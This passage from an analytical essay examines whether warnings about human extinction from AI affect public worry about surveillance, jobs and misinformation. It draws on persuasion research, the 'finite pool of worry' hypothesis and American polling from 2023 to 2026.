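The door-in-the-face effect is small. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) pooled many experiments and found that using the technique had a correlation of 0.14 with people agreeing to a request and 0.08 with their carrying it out. If half of all participants carry out the request, a correlation of 0.08 means that 54 per cent do so with the technique and 46 per cent without it. An earlier review, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found that the technique works only for requests that benefit others and only when the second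 request follows quickly, whereas proposals for surveillance often come months apart.

Making an extreme request first can also backfire. In experiments with 710 participants, people who tended to think abstractly were less likely to agree to a small request after refusing an extreme one, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013). Debates about extinction and liberty are very abstract, so a minister who wants station cameras might do better to ask for them directly.

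### Radicals and moderates

Political movements can produce a similar effect without anyone retreating, because one group makes the extreme demand and another makes the moderate one. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. The moderate group gained support when the radicals used tactics such as destroying property. Its description had not changed, but it seemed less radical by comparison, and people identified with it more.

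This is a contrast effect, and it raised acceptance as well as changing a rating. But the gain came from radical tactics and not from a radical agenda alone, so an academic paper that proposes a tracking tag for everyone might do little to raise acceptance of a moderate plan to install cameras.

Later results are mixed. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank* (2024), gave people invented newspaper articles about protests. In the first experiment, on university catering in Britain (485 participants), a radical group increased support for the moderates. In the second, on fracking in the United States (455 participants), the moderates gained no support and the radicals lost some. Radical tactics may also damage the cause that both groups share, as they did in three experiments reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*.

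These mechanisms don't favour surveillance over regulation. A campaigner who demands a worldwide halt to AI development and then settles for safety audits is using the same tactic as the minister with the tracking tags. An AI executive could also use it, by raising the prospect of a ban and then offering to accept light rules. If the tactic depends on concession, it will mostly help people who made the extreme demand themselves. Many of those who warn of extinction are asking for limits on AI companies, so their compromises will most likely lead to weaker limits on those companies. Street cameras would gain support this way only if the people asking for them had first asked for something worse.

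## Whether fear of extinction displaces other worries about AI

Extinction warnings could also displace other worries about AI. Someone who lies awake thinking about extinction may have no worry left for the cameras on her street. Psychologists call the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry the "finite pool of worry."

### A limit on worry and a limit on attention

The idea goes back to 1991, when Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people have limited emotional resources for coping with losses, and that these resources recover over time. The psychologist Elke Weber later applied it to risks such as climate change. On this view, when worry about one danger goes up, worry about others goes down, even if those dangers have not changed.

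In its strictest form, the theory is that a person's worries always add up to the same total. Suppose a woman has 100 units of worry, with 20 each for extinction, jobs, privacy, misinformation and her mortgage. If extinction rises to 40, the other four must fall by a total of 20. But her worries about AI could all rise together if she worried less about her mortgage. A survey with questions only about AI therefore cannot refute this strict form, though it can test the version that matters to the critics, in which fear of extinction reduces worry about other AI harms.

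A limit on attention is much harder to deny, because a day has 24 hours and a front page has room for only a few stories. It also has different consequences. Someone who has not thought about face recognition for a month may be just as worried when a pollster mentions it, but she will not have written to her council about it during that month.

Even when attention is limited, coverage of extinction need not take time away from other AI harms. Suppose a television channel gives AI two minutes a week, with 30 seconds on extinction and 90 on other harms. After a well-known researcher resigns in alarm, the channel gives AI eight minutes, six of them on extinction. Other harms now get two minutes instead of 90 seconds, even though their share of the coverage has fallen from 75 to 25 per cent. Someone who compared only the shares could conclude that extinction had displaced them.

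### What the pandemic did to worry about the climate

Covid-19 was a good test of the theory because it was a frightening new danger that arrived when many people were already worried about climate change. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

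Assuming a correlation of 0.7 between people's answers in the two surveys, a panel of that size had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average drop as small as 0.05 standard deviations. But other events between the surveys could also have affected people's concern, which might have risen further without the pandemic.

Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues (2023) looked at worry and attention separately. People paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic, as expected if attention is limited. But greater worry about Covid went with greater worry about the climate, the opposite of what we would expect if people had a finite pool of worry. One explanation is that anxiety spreads from one danger to another.

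The radon experiments are a partial exception, because non-smokers who read that smoking causes lung cancer became less concerned about radon. Smoking is an alternative explanation for the same disease, but Covid is not an alternative explanation for global warming, nor is extinction one for wrongful arrests. The pandemic therefore seems a better guide than radon to worries about AI.

### Attention can change how bad a risk seems

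Attention and worry are partly linked, because people tend to find a risk more serious when they attend to it. In the first experiment of *Attention Increases Environmental Risk Perception* (Mrkva, Cole and Van Boven, 2020), 105 students learned to match pictures, such as smoggy skies and dirty streams, to ten environmental risks. They then searched for a target risk as the pictures appeared one after another. Afterward, they judged the risks they had searched for to be more severe, more frightening and a higher priority than the others.

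Two later experiments used subtler cues. In one, a rectangle flashed on one side of the screen just before two pictures appeared. In the other, participants looked for letters near one of the pictures. Participants tended to choose the risk on the side that had drawn their attention as the more severe. The researchers showed all the pictures for the same amount of time, so familiarity does not explain the results.

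If the same happens with AI, headlines about extinction could make extinction seem worse and surveillance seem milder by comparison, even though nobody has argued that surveillance is mild. Displacement could then affect how severe people think a harm is, as well as how long they spend thinking about it. But the experiments compared risks that people attended to with risks they did not, so they do not show that the neglected risks came to seem less severe than before.

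Reading about human extinction from AI may make people pay less attention to AI surveillance cameras if they focus on extinction, or more if they focus on AI.

### The case that the worries rise together

The critics treat worries about AI as competing, so that more worry about extinction means less worry about other harms. The opposing argument, that one worry increases the other, starts from the observation that a new reason to fear something rarely makes its other faults less alarming. For example, someone who learns that their car's brakes may fail does not usually worry less about its airbags.

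Some remedies address both extinction and more moderate harms. Slowing AI development would give governments more time to deal with job losses as well as the risk of extinction, and a law requiring companies to report accidents could cover both kinds of harm. Other remedies compete for the same money and staff. If a regulator has ten inspectors, assigning more of them to check whether a model can design a virus leaves fewer to check hiring software.

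Committed campaigners may also be a special case. Some people who work on extinction dismiss bias and misinformation, and some reverse the critics' complaint, saying that arguments over bias have made politicians hostile to anything called AI safety. Concern about bias could crowd out concern about extinction whether or not the reverse happens.

Erich Grunewald made an early check of the distraction argument in December 2023, after extinction had been in the news for months. Grunewald looked at new policies, internet searches, the social media followings of people who campaign on current harms, funding for organisations that work on those harms, and the history of environmentalism. None of this was conclusive alone, but together it gave some reason to think that attention to extinction had not reduced attention to current harms. The weakness is that ChatGPT had made everything about AI more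 prominent, so interest in current harms could have grown even if attention to extinction had slowed that growth. For example, interest in bias might have grown by 20 per cent when it would otherwise have grown by 40.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, once believed the distraction argument. After Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He does not think the argument has held up for policy either. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he has seen many cases in which safety campaigners and ethics campaigners benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's judgement, but it covers institutions, which opinion experiments do not.

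### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives". Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

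If fear of extinction displaces other worries about AI, and that fear rose that autumn, the other worries should have fallen, or at least risen less than they otherwise would have. The first step is to check whether fear of extinction did rise.

It is surprisingly hard to tell how many Americans fear extinction from AI, because polls give different figures. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters a similar question in the early summer of 2026, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) puts the figure at 27 per cent. Politico surveyed over 2,000 adults in September, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial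 Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern.

| Pollster or client | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | September 2026 | There is at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
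| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Differences in wording are probably most of the reason why fear of extinction appears to halve in the spring and then almost triple. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15 per cent could reasonably call it moderate and be very concerned about it, but would not call extinction likely. That person would answer no to The Argument's poll and yes to both September polls without changing their mind.

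One set of figures does come from the same pollster over time. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. The rise among liberals could have happened at any point in those three years, so it cannot be attributed to the September warnings.

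Landymore reports that only 26 per cent of people in Politico's poll thought AI leaders were raising the risk of extinction as a marketing stunt. Because people took the warnings seriously, it matters more how the warnings affected their other worries.

### The same question asked twice

The best evidence on other worries about AI comes from poll questions repeated with identical wording. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and Pew Research Center (2026) both report results from repeated questions. YouGov asked about several specific AI harms in March 2025 and again a few months later.

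| Question | Pollster | Earlier answer | Later answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 |
| The same | Quinnipiac | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | Quinnipiac | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March 2026) | +10 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | +14 |
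| I am concerned that AI may make my job obsolete (employed people) | Quinnipiac | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) | +9 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | Pew | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) | +7 |
| I am very concerned about misleading deepfakes | YouGov | 58% (March 2025) | 63% (mid-2025) | +5 |

Only the second row compares polls from before and after the September warnings. It shows a fall of two points, which would be consistent with displacement but could easily be due to chance. If each poll had about 1,000 participants, the 95 per cent interval for the change would run from a fall of about six points to a rise of about two. That would rule out a large fall in everyday worries about AI, but not a drop of three or four points.

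The other rows are about earlier periods, but they are still evidence against a strong version of displacement, because ordinary worries grew while extinction warnings were in the news throughout. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* likewise reports that more people than before thought AI did more harm than good and expected it to reduce the number of jobs. The rise in Quinnipiac's daily-life figure between April 2025 and March 2026 came mostly from a drop in the share with no opinion, which fell by seven points, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by four.

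Pew's longest series covers the period when extinction first became big news. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction between those surveys, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time then. The figure has hardly changed since, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026. Expectations of job losses rose over the last two of those years, so particular worries can change while the overall figure stays stable.

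Comparisons between pollsters can be misleading. In a May 2026 poll by The Economist and YouGov, 71 per cent said AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, the polling centre AP-NORC put the figure at 64 per cent, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The two pollsters recruit people differently and may offer different answers to choose from, so the lower figure does not show that the warnings had calmed people down. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can, as 37 per cent did in Pew's survey.

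### Privacy, surveillance and misinformation

The available figures on the harms that most concern the critics are mainly baselines from before September. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) found that in April 2026, 63 per cent of American voters said AI hurt privacy and 13 per cent said it helped, while 56 per cent said it hurt job creation and 21 per cent said it helped. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 65 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. *Will AI harm humans?*, also from CBS News, found that by September most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that job losses were still among their concerns.

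Another YouGov survey, also from before the warnings, was about technology in general. In it, 84 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83 per cent about privacy and 76 per cent about government surveillance. Only 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Even if fear of extinction had displaced some of these other worries, most Americans still had them.

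These percentages also have more room to fall than to rise. Concern about misinformation, at 84 per cent, can rise by at most 16 points, so a pollster who repeated the question after September could readily detect a large drop. A loss of intensity would be easier to miss, because someone who went from "very" to "somewhat" concerned would still be counted as concerned.

### Making people choose

In a Quinnipiac poll in September, weeks after Coxon's resignation, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. The warnings had not made rogue AI the dominant fear. But people could use AI to engineer a virus that kills as many people as a rogue machine could, so those who chose human misuse may not have been thinking of moderate harms.

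The Argument's poll shows that fear of extinction rarely affects voters' political priorities. Although 27 per cent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2 per cent who both expected extinction and made AI a priority.

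Those 2 per cent make up about a third of the 6 per cent who prioritised AI, a share not much higher than the 27 per cent of all voters who expected extinction. So most people who prioritised AI had other reasons. Extinction could normally push jobs or privacy off someone's list of priorities only if it was on the list itself, and before September it was on very few people's lists. Rounding makes these small percentages imprecise, and the warnings may have changed them.

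AP-NORC's September figures support the same conclusion. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and eight in ten wanted the same for protecting American workers. Since these shares add up to 160 per cent, at least 60 per cent must have wanted both.

Concern about extinction has grown much more among liberals than among conservatives, so if it displaced other worries, liberals should have lost more of them. In AP-NORC's poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to protect workers, while 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the same month, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). This comparison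 is rough because liberals and Democrats are different groups, and because party loyalties affect views of AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, including who is president.

### Why the polls cannot settle it

At the time of the September warnings, an election campaign was under way in the United States, opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was spreading, and people kept encountering AI at work. Any of these could have raised worries about jobs and privacy while fear of extinction lowered them.

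General unease is a bigger problem. When YouGov repeated its questions in 2025, the share of people who were very concerned rose by five points each for deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and the decline of face-to-face contact. People had probably become more negative about AI as a whole, since separate changes of mind about four problems are unlikely to have been the same size. Similarly, people who would not want AI to manage their money or drive their taxi were more likely to oppose its use for military analysis, according to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026).

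A general rise in unease could hide displacement. If the warnings raised every AI worry by six points, but fear of extinction lowered worry about jobs by two, a poll would show worry about jobs rising by four points and would not reveal the two-point reduction. The warnings would still have increased worry about jobs overall, which is not what the critics say happens.

Question order can also change answers, even when the wording is identical. If Quinnipiac's interviewers asked about human survival before daily life in the September poll, contrast between the two questions could explain some of the two-point fall. Assimilation could equally have kept the figure from falling further.

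By asking the same people about extinction and surveillance before and after a burst of warnings, researchers could see whether those whose fear of extinction rose most became less worried about surveillance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has a suitable panel, since 1,241 of the 1,320 adults it surveyed about AI in June and July had also answered in February and March. With 1,241 people, or about 740 after allowing for the survey's weighting, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.1 between the two changes.

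A negative correlation between fear of extinction and worry about other AI harms would be good evidence of displacement, because changes in general mood would push both in the same direction. A positive correlation would be harder to interpret, since it might reflect mood alone.

### Using AI is not the same as accepting its harms

Most of these questions measure concern. SmarterArticles finds it puzzling that people say AI may destroy humanity and then keep using it. In the October 2025 YouGov poll, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. About half of Britons use AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes an international Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users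 tended to be more fearful about the future.

Use and worry have grown together in the United States as well. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people in Quinnipiac's polls who had used AI for research rose from 37 to 51 per cent, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44 to 55. There are simpler explanations for this than fear of extinction making people tolerant of lesser harms. Chatbots have become more useful, and one person giving them up would barely reduce the risk of extinction. A worried person may use a chatbot for the same reason that someone worried about climate change takes a diesel bus to work when there is no other.

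Chatbot use is also weak evidence that people accept surveillance, because they choose to use chatbots and get something in return. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* addresses the critics' concern more directly. It reports that 72 per cent of American adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024, but that people are far less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may still object to software that decides whether the police should stop her.

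Some of the autumn polls asked what people would give up. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. In October most Americans opposed building more data centres, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). These answers suggest that the public was generally reluctant to put up with AI's downsides after the warnings. But the questions were about companies and data centres, and a person who wants strict rules for Anthropic might still welcome face recognition at her local station.
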